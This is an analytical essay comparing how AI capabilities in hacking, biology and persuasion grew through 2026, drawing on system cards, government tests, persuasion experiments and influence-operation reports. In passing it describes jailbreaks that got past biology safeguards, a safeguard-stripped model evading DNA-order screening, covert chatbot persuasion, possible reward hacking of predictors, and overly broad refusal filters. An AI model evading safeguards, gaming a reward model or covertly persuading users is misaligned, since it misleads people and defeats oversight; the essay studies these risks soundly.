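By 2026 the harder question was whether models could help create new kinds of weapons. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but concluded it had not crossed the threshold for new ones. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.

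Outside reviewers questioned the evidence for a similar decision about Mythos 5.1. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that, to the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for this threshold since 28 May 2026. It recommends independent risk assessments and more tests with human participants. This criticism seems fair, because a model's abilities can improve beyond what an old set of questions can measure.

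In September, OpenAI again placed GPT-6 Astra in the High category as a precaution. Astra passed the company's thresholds on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The fourth test involved correcting errors in published protocols. Astra scored 45.4% on it, even with refusals counted as correct, below the 54% that OpenAI uses as a high expert score.

Refusals make a model's biological ability hard to measure because they lower its raw score. On a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, or 90.0% with refusals counted as correct, which corresponds to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. If it had answered the refused questions as accurately as the rest, it would have scored about 86%, still above the 80% threshold. Better safety training can therefore make biological progress look slower than it is in raw scores and faster in adjusted ones.

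OpenAI used four other tests to judge whether Astra belonged in the "Critical" category, which includes helping experts create a highly dangerous new threat:

| What the model had to predict | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, best result | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble properly | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.60 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
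| How well some viruses enter animal cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | – | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four thresholds and clearly improved on Sol in only one of the three tests that allow a comparison. OpenAI set the thresholds partly by surveying experts and calls them preliminary, so missing them is better evidence that Astra has important weaknesses than of how far it is from being dangerous.

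In each test, a program compared the model's predictions with unpublished measurements from experiments that scientists had already done. Recorded experiments can therefore make biological predictions quick to check, but only for cases that someone has already measured. OpenAI is retiring an older test in which models designed DNA and another AI model predicted how well it would work. A better score on that test might only have meant that the model designing the DNA had learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

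The safeguards also reduce risk directly. AISI looked for ways to make two leading systems, released six months apart, answer nearly any dangerous biology question. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. AISI has still got past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Protection also varies between systems. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best systems refused over 90%.

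Strict filters also hinder legitimate work. Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, passes many biology questions to a weaker model. The blogger thezvi calls the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and Anthropic admits that the filters are stricter than it would like. Users of open-weight models face no such filters.

### From advice to harm

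Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, but only about one in 17 completed the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention, combine the separate steps and produce something usable. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one.

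Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests. SecureBio tested whether models could get around this screening, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards removed usually got past one commercial screening program. The method was already known, and SecureBio thought it would be inconvenient for a malicious person to use. The result weakens one barrier in theory, but does not show that anyone could obtain dangerous material.

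Slow feedback makes both learning and misuse harder. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could send DNA for sequencing and get results within 24 hours, but growing cells took days. A participant who got one useful result per session would have had 39 by the end of the trial.

Chemistry also involves restricted materials and dangerous practical work, but these obstacles may be larger or smaller than those in biology. The results from AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic described above include no laboratory trial in chemistry, so there is little basis for estimating how much AI would help a beginner.

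These limits may weaken as AI takes on more laboratory work. If a robot handles the liquids, the person running it needs less manual skill, and SecureBio already tests whether models can write code for such robots. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that OpenAI and the biosecurity startup Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 suggest improvements to real wet-lab work. A well-funded group could also hire skilled people and use AI to make them more productive, which is the kind of help Anthropic worried Mythos 5 could provide.

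The argument that AI will overcome the physical limits through automation is stronger for skill than for materials or time. A robot can repeat a procedure accurately and run many experiments at once, but it doesn't make cells grow faster. Somebody still has to supply the materials, and a company that rents out automated laboratories can check its customers and what they order.

### Proteins checked by experiment

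OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how its general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, and how a laboratory tested whether the proteins worked. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to attach to five target proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the sequences of building blocks and helped choose which designs to test.

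The laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, gives these figures and compares the success rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The rates may not be directly comparable, because some targets are easier than others.

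In a second experiment, the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, which is easier than designing a new protein. Of 182 redesigned sequences for one type of small antibody, 128 (70%) attached to their targets. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five antibodies used as medicines, 179 (66%) still did.

An 11% success rate can be very useful when a laboratory can test many designs in parallel, since testing 26 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. But the first experiment produced only 322 verdicts, about 1% as many as Xiaomi's model received in one training step, and each required making and testing a real protein. Attaching to a target is also one of the easier properties to check, and it doesn't show that a protein would work as a medicine, let alone cause harm. OpenAI did not test harmful designs.

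This is good evidence that general-purpose models are improving at practical biology, even though reliable feedback is slow. It is weaker evidence about misuse by beginners, because professionals chose the targets, used specialised software and ran the experiments.

### Known misuse

None of the system cards, government tests or trials described above reports a confirmed case of someone using AI to make or use a biological or chemical weapon. This doesn't settle whether it has happened, because these documents mainly assess what models can do, and a government that stopped a plot might keep it secret. The public evidence of growing biological risk consists of test scores, a few trials and developers' judgements, while the evidence for hacking also includes investigated attacks with identifiable victims.

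## Persuasion over the same years

Persuasion is easier to test than a biological weapon, because researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after they talk to a model. But these experiments measure changes in survey answers, which don't show whether a model could swing an election.

### Opinion, behaviour and influence

In a typical experiment, participants rate how much they agree with a political statement, from 0 to 100. Some then talk to a model that tries to persuade them, while a control group has no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups afterwards:

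persuasive effect = average agreement in the persuasion group − average agreement in the control group

If the averages are 60 and 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five may have moved by 50, so a 10-point effect doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

A change of opinion may not change behaviour. Someone can come to think better of a charity and still give it nothing. Influence on a whole society also depends on how many people hear the message and how long the effect lasts:

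total influence ≈ people reached × average effect × share of the effect that lasts

A chatbot that moves 1,000 people by 10 points has a tenth of the total influence of an advertisement that moves a million people by 0.1 points, if both effects last equally long.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest of these experiments, led by researchers at AISI, was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). It tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults, across 707 political positions, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

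Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing used for pretraining adding about 1.6 points. Training after pretraining mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size.

Models told to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

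The more persuasive models and methods also tended to be less accurate. Across the study, 81% of the models' factual claims were mostly accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o, telling it to rely on facts lowered that share from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making very many claims may run out of reliable ones.

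Propagandists often want people to believe something false, and models can help with that too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories. Telling a model to say only accurate things made it much less effective at promoting a conspiracy theory, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. Those safeguards work only where the developer controls the model and its instructions.

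### Training on people's reactions

Hackenburg's team also trained models specifically to persuade. This bears directly on the third premise, that automatic checking explains why hacking ability grew faster, because no program can look up whether an argument changed someone's mind. The researchers built a substitute, called a reward model, in four steps:

1. People discussed a political issue with a model and rated their agreement before and after. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations.
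2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how much the person's opinion would change.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies to each message.
4. The reward model scored the replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that choosing among possible replies added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 for two open-weight Llama models, an increase of about a third. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

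The reward model only chose between replies, and the persuading model's parameters never changed, so this was not reinforcement learning. But a developer could use the same scores as a training reward, much as developers already use models that predict people's preferences. The persuading model might then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of becoming more convincing.

Collecting the reactions took about 8,400 hours of people's time, at nine minutes for each of 56,283 conversations. That many conversations would supply only a little over two of Xiaomi's training steps for MiMo-V2.6. Once the reward model exists, it can score replies without any participants. Persuasion can therefore be optimised quickly, but the check is only as good as the reward model's predictions.

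Training models to imitate successful examples worked less well for persuasion than for hacking. The researchers trained the Llama models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations and found no significant gain. In CTF-Dojo, copying fewer than 500 successful attacks had raised a model's score by ten points. This may be because a captured flag is good evidence that an attack worked, while a person's opinion can shift for reasons that have little to do with the replies in the conversation.

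### Debate champions and canvassers

By 2026 models were more persuasive than experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The people being persuaded were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
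|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were skilled and had time and incentive to prepare. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

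The models' main advantage was speed. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell when claims were false. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was limited to human length and speed. The result therefore applies to typed conversations between strangers and may not hold for speech, where a model can't deliver information several times faster than a person.

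A separate experiment measured behaviour by letting 2,888 people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than changing a vote.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

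### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these participants were paid to discuss a set topic. To study ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some voters to a version that argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. Another group used the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

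| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The last row counts people who switched between supporting the payment and not supporting it, so its 21 points aren't comparable with the 10 to 13 points in the AISI experiments. The middle row is more comparable, and its 0.49 is about 12% of the four points a five-point scale spans, in line with the other studies. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although the more precise measure in the first row showed a small effect.

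The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. When it did mention basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who saw more of these passing mentions weren't more persuaded.

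Users with the covert version were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but it would then be easier to catch. The experiment covered only one issue and used a deliberately restrained chatbot, so it doesn't set an upper limit on covert persuasion. It is still the best evidence that the large effects in surveys depend on people agreeing to the conversation.

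### Is there a growth rate?

Measuring how fast AI persuasion has grown requires running the same test on the best models of successive years, which none of these experiments did. AISI plots persuasive effect against training compute rather than release date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but it compared the models at only one point in time.

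The two versions of GPT-4o are the closest thing to a series over time. The persuasive effect rose from 8.6 points with the older version to 11.8 points with the newer one, seven months later. At that rate it would double about every 16 months, but this estimate is based on a single pair of models. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, tested in the same experiment as the newer version, had effects of only 10.5 and 9.1 points.

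Comparing Hackenburg's two studies doesn't help much either. Models told to use facts averaged 10.6 points in the 2025 study and about 13 in the 2026 one, a rise of roughly a fifth. But the later study used ten positions that the debaters had picked as the easiest to argue for, while the earlier one used hundreds. The setting can matter far more than a year of progress. In an experiment with voters before national elections, chatbots shifted support for a candidate by a little over two points in the United States and by about ten in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian magazine.

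A doubling time is also a poor fit for a scale that ends at 100. If people start at 50 on average, their average can't move by more than 50 points, so an effect of 13 points can't double twice, to 52.

AI has become more persuasive, but how quickly is less clear. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was about as persuasive as people on average. By 2026, leading models beat debate champions. These results rank AI against people but don't measure how fast it improved.

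### Influence campaigns

In May 2024, OpenAI reported on several covert influence campaigns that had used its models. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for the company, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped them produce more material and translate it, but did not help with their main problem, which was getting the material in front of people in a credible way.

Two campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026, one from Russia and one from Iran, got further (*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the staff's own research, not AI text (Antoniuk 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

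The operators also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. NPR found a local report of one such event (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). A Polish outlet covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has come across.

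This is good evidence that the operation reached people, but weak evidence about what AI contributed. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. The fake authority and the unwitting staff are old methods that don't need a language model.

AI mattered more in the Iranian campaign. Its operators used ChatGPT to pitch and polish articles by seven invented journalists, and small outlets around the world published almost 100 of the articles. One outlet, Middle East Monitor, ran at least 21. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. Some of the articles were easier to place, such as those in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can post without review. Nobody has shown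 how many people read the articles or whether reading them changed any opinions.

Neither campaign is known to have relied on a model arguing at length with one person, which is what the experiments tested. This may change, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations have begun to hold such conversations. AI saves less money than it may seem to, because getting people's attention is still expensive. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) quotes an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

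The known campaigns show no sign of mass persuasion, and the covert chatbot experiment gives a good reason to think it would be hard. But Tadepalli's conclusion that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world is too strong, because someone whose opinion has shifted may never know why, whereas a company usually finds out eventually that its files are gone.

### Phishing and deepfake fraud

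Some crimes involve both persuasion and hacking. A phishing message tricks someone into revealing a password, opening a harmful file or sending money. A deepfake is AI-made audio or video that imitates a real person, such as a manager asking for an urgent payment. An attacker using either has to change what a person believes and does, and the result may be a break-in or a theft.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with both phishing and malware, which most people would call cybercrime. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam in which a fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia, partly with an automated chatbot, without needing to hack anything.

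The choice of category can reverse the comparison, as these invented numbers show:

| Invented cases | 2024 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins through software flaws | 20 | 100 | 5 times |
| Phishing and deepfake fraud | 10 | 80 | 8 times |
| Influence campaigns | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| Break-ins plus fraud | 30 | 180 | 6 times |
| Influence campaigns plus fraud | 15 | 90 | 6 times |

Whether hacking or persuasion grows faster depends on how fraud is classified. Counting fraud as hacking makes hacking grow sixfold and persuasion only double, while counting it as persuasion makes persuasion grow sixfold and hacking fivefold. This classification problem affects real data too, since more than a third of the 2024 cases in Miessler's record of AI hacking involve faked video or cloned voices.

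Programs can also check some results of fraud. A server can record whether someone entered a password, and a bank account shows whether the money arrived. These signals are quick and reliable, unlike opinion surveys. But each one requires a real person to respond, and a person who has spotted one fake message can't be reset for the next attempt the way a practice machine can.

To test whether hacking has grown faster because exploits can be checked automatically, it is better to count fraud as persuasion or as its own category. A phishing email deceives a person and needn't use any software flaw. If phishing counts as hacking, the effects of better writing and voice cloning will look like evidence that automatic checking sped up hacking. When an attacker uses a deceptive email to get in and an exploit to go further, it is best to count the two steps separately.

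## Did cyber rise faster, and is automatic checking the reason?

Results for hacking, biology and persuasion come in different units, but their growth can be compared indirectly by how quickly models' abilities doubled, when they passed human experts, when developers and governments took precautions, and how often people have misused the models.

### Four ways to compare the risks

Only hacking has a usable doubling time, AISI's figure of 4.7 months. Persuasion has one rough figure from a single pair of models, and biology has none. Even within hacking, the growth rate depends on what is measured. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's models steal simulated money from 12 blockchain programs. Among recent models, the total stolen doubled every 0.7 months, a rate that would multiply it more than 100,000-fold in a year. The models'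 skill is growing far more slowly than that, but the total can jump because cracking one more program can add millions of dollars.

AISI tested models on both hacking and biology between early 2024 and late 2025, which allows a rougher comparison. Odds, the number of successes for each failure, are a fair way to compare percentages that start at different levels. On apprentice-level hacking tasks, the best models went from about 10% to 50%, a ninefold rise in the odds from one success per nine failures to one per failure. On biology questions, they went from about 38% of the marks to 61%, a rise in the odds of about 2.5-fold.

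This only weakly supports the second premise, that hacking ability grew faster than the other abilities. The hacking tasks required a model to use tools over many steps, while the biology test consisted of written questions. Models became much better at using tools in those years, so the gap may be due more to the kind of test than to the subject.

Models beat PhD-level biologists on AISI's questions in early 2024, more than a year before any model completed an expert-level hacking task. Results showing that models beat elite debaters came in 2026. These milestones aren't equally difficult, since beating the average biologist's exam score is different from completing a hacking task that requires ten years of experience.

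Biological safeguards also came before comparable ones for hacking. Anthropic tightened its biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI did so in July. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar step by Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk. In December 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of its High category for cyber risk. GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model in that category on 5 February 2026. By then, OpenAI was routinely treating new models as High in biology.

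Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. In June it released Fable 5 with classifiers that pass risky hacking requests to a weaker model, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. Precautions for biology therefore came before those for hacking, by about seven months at OpenAI and 11 at Anthropic. Two government agencies also acted on hacking in December 2026. The NCSC issued a warning to every organisation, and the National Security Agency reportedly asked for a pause in research on cryptography.

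Known misuse gives the opposite order, with hundreds of documented cases in hacking and no confirmed weapon in biology.

| Comparison | Hacking | Biology and chemistry | Persuasion | Furthest ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4.7 months, up to early 2026 | None | No reliable figure | Can't tell |
| Passing experts | First expert-level task in April 2025 | Biology questions in early 2024 | Elite debaters by 2026 | Biology |
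| Developers' precautions | February to June 2026 | May to July 2025 | None in these announcements | Biology |
| Known misuse | Hundreds of cases | No confirmed weapon | Several campaigns, effect unknown | Hacking |

The rows conflict partly because the middle two don't measure growth. A field can pass a threshold early because it started higher or because the threshold was low. AI hacking ability started low and rose quickly. Models completed no expert-level tasks before April 2025 and had a 73% success rate on them a year later. In biology, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored barely higher than its predecessor on knowledge tests.

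Hacking ability therefore probably grew faster than biological ability from 2024 to 2026. It is harder to say whether it grew faster than persuasion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that even without its safety training, the model was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign by itself. By then, models were already completing whole attacks on simulated networks.

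### The judgement of the International AI Safety Report

The report by Bengio and colleagues is the broadest attempt to compare these risks. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence "uneven". They find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cyber security risks, but the evidence for some other risks depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

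They found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their attacks, but could not tell whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall. They describe manipulation with AI as documented but "not yet widespread". In biology, they were very unsure what the test results mean for real risk, partly because researchers who test whether AI helps people make weapons could break national security laws or international treaties. Evidence is therefore scarce, which does not show that the risk is small.

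The report doesn't rank the risks by growth, but it does judge how far AI contributed to several trends in cybercrime and influence operations between 2024 and 2025:

| Threat | AI's contribution to the trend |
|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Very likely |
| Influence operations | Likely |
| Developing attacks | Some, but probably secondary to other causes |
| Stealing data and passwords | Limited, and probably secondary to other causes |

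At the end of 2025, AI's clearest effects were on deceiving people. It contributed less to the technical side of hacking, which counts somewhat against the claim that AI-enabled hacking grew faster. But the report covers only evidence published before December 2025, and by then nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish. If AI-enabled hacking has outpaced other kinds of misuse in the real world, it did so mostly in 2026.

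### How practice on ordinary code could teach hacking

The third premise is that automatic checking is the main reason for the difference. The most serious rival explanation is that models became better at programming and working independently, which also made them better at hacking.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to fix bugs. The model receives a copy of the booking site's program, a complaint that some customers can't book, and a set of tests. It gets a reward if the tests pass after its repair. To earn the reward it has to:

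1. read unfamiliar code and guess where the fault is
2. write a form entry that should trigger the fault
3. run the program and read the error message
4. revise the guess and try again
5. correct the code

Someone looking for a proof of concept needs the first four steps. Training reinforces all the steps in a successful attempt, so the model practises most of the search for a vulnerability even though nobody rewards it for hacking. Turning the crash into control of the server takes further skills, such as understanding the program's memory layout, but people also use those skills to debug ordinary software.

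Automatic checking would still matter in this account, but it would be the use of tests to check ordinary code, whereas the claim is about checking exploits. Hacking should have grown faster than software engineering if rewards for exploits gave it an additional boost, and at about the same rate if it simply improved along with programming.

In AISI's figures, AI hacking and software capabilities grew at about the same rate, with doubling times of 4.7 months for hacking and 4.2 for software. The difference may be noise, because the hacking estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which model AISI leaves out.

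That is good evidence against a large extra effect from exploit rewards, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. Developers may have trained models on both hacking and software tasks and got similar growth from each. AISI's low token limit may also make recent growth in hacking look slower than it was. The 4.7-month figure leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did much better at hacking than the trend predicted. Adding Mythos Preview to the software data shortens that doubling time only slightly, to 4.0 months, so hacking may have begun to improve faster than software skills in spring 2026.

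AISI also points to METR's finding that time horizons have lengthened in mathematics, competitive programming and operating a computer through its screen. Programs can check the results in all three areas, so the finding fits the idea that checkable skills rise together. But it can't test that idea, because time horizons are much easier to measure where success is easy to score, and the comparison therefore lacks a skill that is hard to check.

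### What developers say about cyber training

If exploit rewards were the main cause, models trained on hacking should have improved much more than models that weren't. OpenAI and Anthropic have said enough about four models to make a rough comparison.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls the model "the first we’ve directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". Two months later, by contrast, Anthropic wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that it "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". The company attributed the model's skill with exploits to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

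| Model | Developer's account of cyber training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Directly trained to find vulnerabilities | Score on CTFs rose from 67.4% to 77.6% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Exploit skill not explicitly trained | 181 working Firefox exploits, against 2 for Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Tried to reduce cyber ability | About level with Opus 4.6 |
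| Opus 5, July 2026 | Avoided training on cyber tasks | Close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws, far behind at exploiting them |

GPT-5.3-Codex, the model trained directly on vulnerabilities, made the less impressive gain. It scored ten points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on CTFs but only 0.4 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, which suggests that the vulnerability training helped. But the CTF gain may have come from better command-line skills instead, since models attempt most hacking tasks at a command line and GPT-5.3-Codex also gained 13 points on a test of those skills. Irregular tested the model and found its hacking ability "materially similar" to that of the two preceding models.

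The improvement with Mythos Preview was far larger. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits from several hundred attempts on known flaws in Firefox, while Mythos Preview produced 181 on the same task. Carlini and colleagues also ran both models on about 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

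If Anthropic's account is right, a very large gain in exploitation ability happened without training aimed at it. But the word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic included security exercises among its coding tasks without setting out to teach exploitation, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Anthropic also has a mild interest in this account, since a dangerous skill sounds better if nobody intended it.

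Opus 5 is a cleaner case, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, yet it still improved at them. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in one of Anthropic's tests, close to Mythos 5's 80%, but turned them into working exploits in only four cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

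General training therefore seems to be enough to make a model very good at finding flaws. The gap in exploitation has at least two possible causes. Mythos 5 may have had cyber training that Opus 5 lacked, which would support the idea that exploit rewards matter. Or Mythos 5 may be a more capable model overall, and exploiting flaws may depend more on overall capability than finding them does. The scores of Xiaomi's two MiMo-V2.6 models fit the second explanation, since the smaller model matched the larger at triggering bugs but fell well behind at exploiting them.

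Opus 4.7 shows that cyber ability doesn't always rise with general ability. "During its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities," Anthropic said, as quoted by ITPro. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the model as ahead of Opus 4.6 overall but similar to it in cyber. The experiment may have worked, or the general gains may have been too small to carry over to cyber. If the experiment worked, developers have some control over how much hacking skill comes with better programming.

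### Bigger budgets and better tests

Models now achieve more partly because of changes outside the model. Attackers and testers let them use far more tokens and give them better scaffolds. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised success rates on one software engineering test by almost 40% compared with a basic one, although AISI found that the advantage had shrunk a year later.

These changes can't explain the 4.7-month doubling time, because AISI gave every model the same token limit and a simple scaffold. They matter more for what models do to real software, where they work together with automatic checking. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, about 1,000 times. The searches cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that could let an attacker remotely crash any affected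 machine.

In each search, the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. A memory-error detector could then confirm any real memory error. Carlini and colleagues call such errors "particularly easy to verify". They had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real.

A hypothetical case shows why this is so useful. If one search in 200 finds a serious flaw, the chance that 1,000 searches find at least one is:

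1 − (1 − 1/200)^1,000 ≈ 99%

The detector picks out the successful attempts, so nobody has to read the other 995 or so. If a model wrote 1,000 laboratory protocols and five of them would work, someone would have to try them in a laboratory to find out which five. The model is right equally often in both cases, but a hacker can make success reliable by paying for more attempts, even when success is rare.

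**Automatic checking can therefore make hacking more dangerous even if it adds nothing to training.** This may be the best argument for the claim, because it doesn't depend on what developers put in their training data. The argument applies mainly to work an attacker can do offline on a copy of the software.

Better tests are another possible explanation. AISI has built progressively harder cyber tests since 2023, and both ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared within weeks of Mythos Preview. AI's hacking ability may therefore seem to have grown faster than its biology ability partly because researchers measure it better. But new tests can't explain a gap between models that attempt the same tasks. On ExploitBench, when all models used the same standard software, Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code in 21 of 41 cases, and no other model did so in any.

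These tests also show how far programs can check an exploit. ExploitBench needs no human or AI judge. For the harder steps, it runs the exploit several times with the program's memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by reusing an address that happened to work once. In ExploitGym, a program confirms that the model has retrieved a secret, but a language model then judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets and used the intended flaw for 157 of them, about 69%. The difference matters to a developer who wants to teach a particular skill, but not to an attacker, who can use any flaw that works.

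### Safeguards, data and the lack of a laboratory

Refusals lower models' scores, but they can't explain much of why biology looks slower than hacking, because OpenAI's adjusted scores and the large laboratory trial both allowed for them. A developer could also hold biology back by removing dangerous material from the training data. But Anthropic has held back cyber training in some of its models, which should have slowed hacking too.

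The supply of training data is a stronger rival explanation. Bengio and colleagues credit large training datasets for models' skill at finding vulnerabilities in public code, and say that results from tests with source code don't reliably carry over to attacks where the code is hidden. A program can confirm a crash equally well in either case, so if checking were all that mattered, hiding the source code should make little difference. A model that learned from vast amounts of source code, however, should do worse without it. But people also find hidden code harder to attack, so the result doesn't rule out a large role for checking.

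Hacking also needs no laboratory, which is probably the main reason misuse has appeared in hacking and not in biology. This explains less about the growth in test scores, because most biology tests need no laboratory either.

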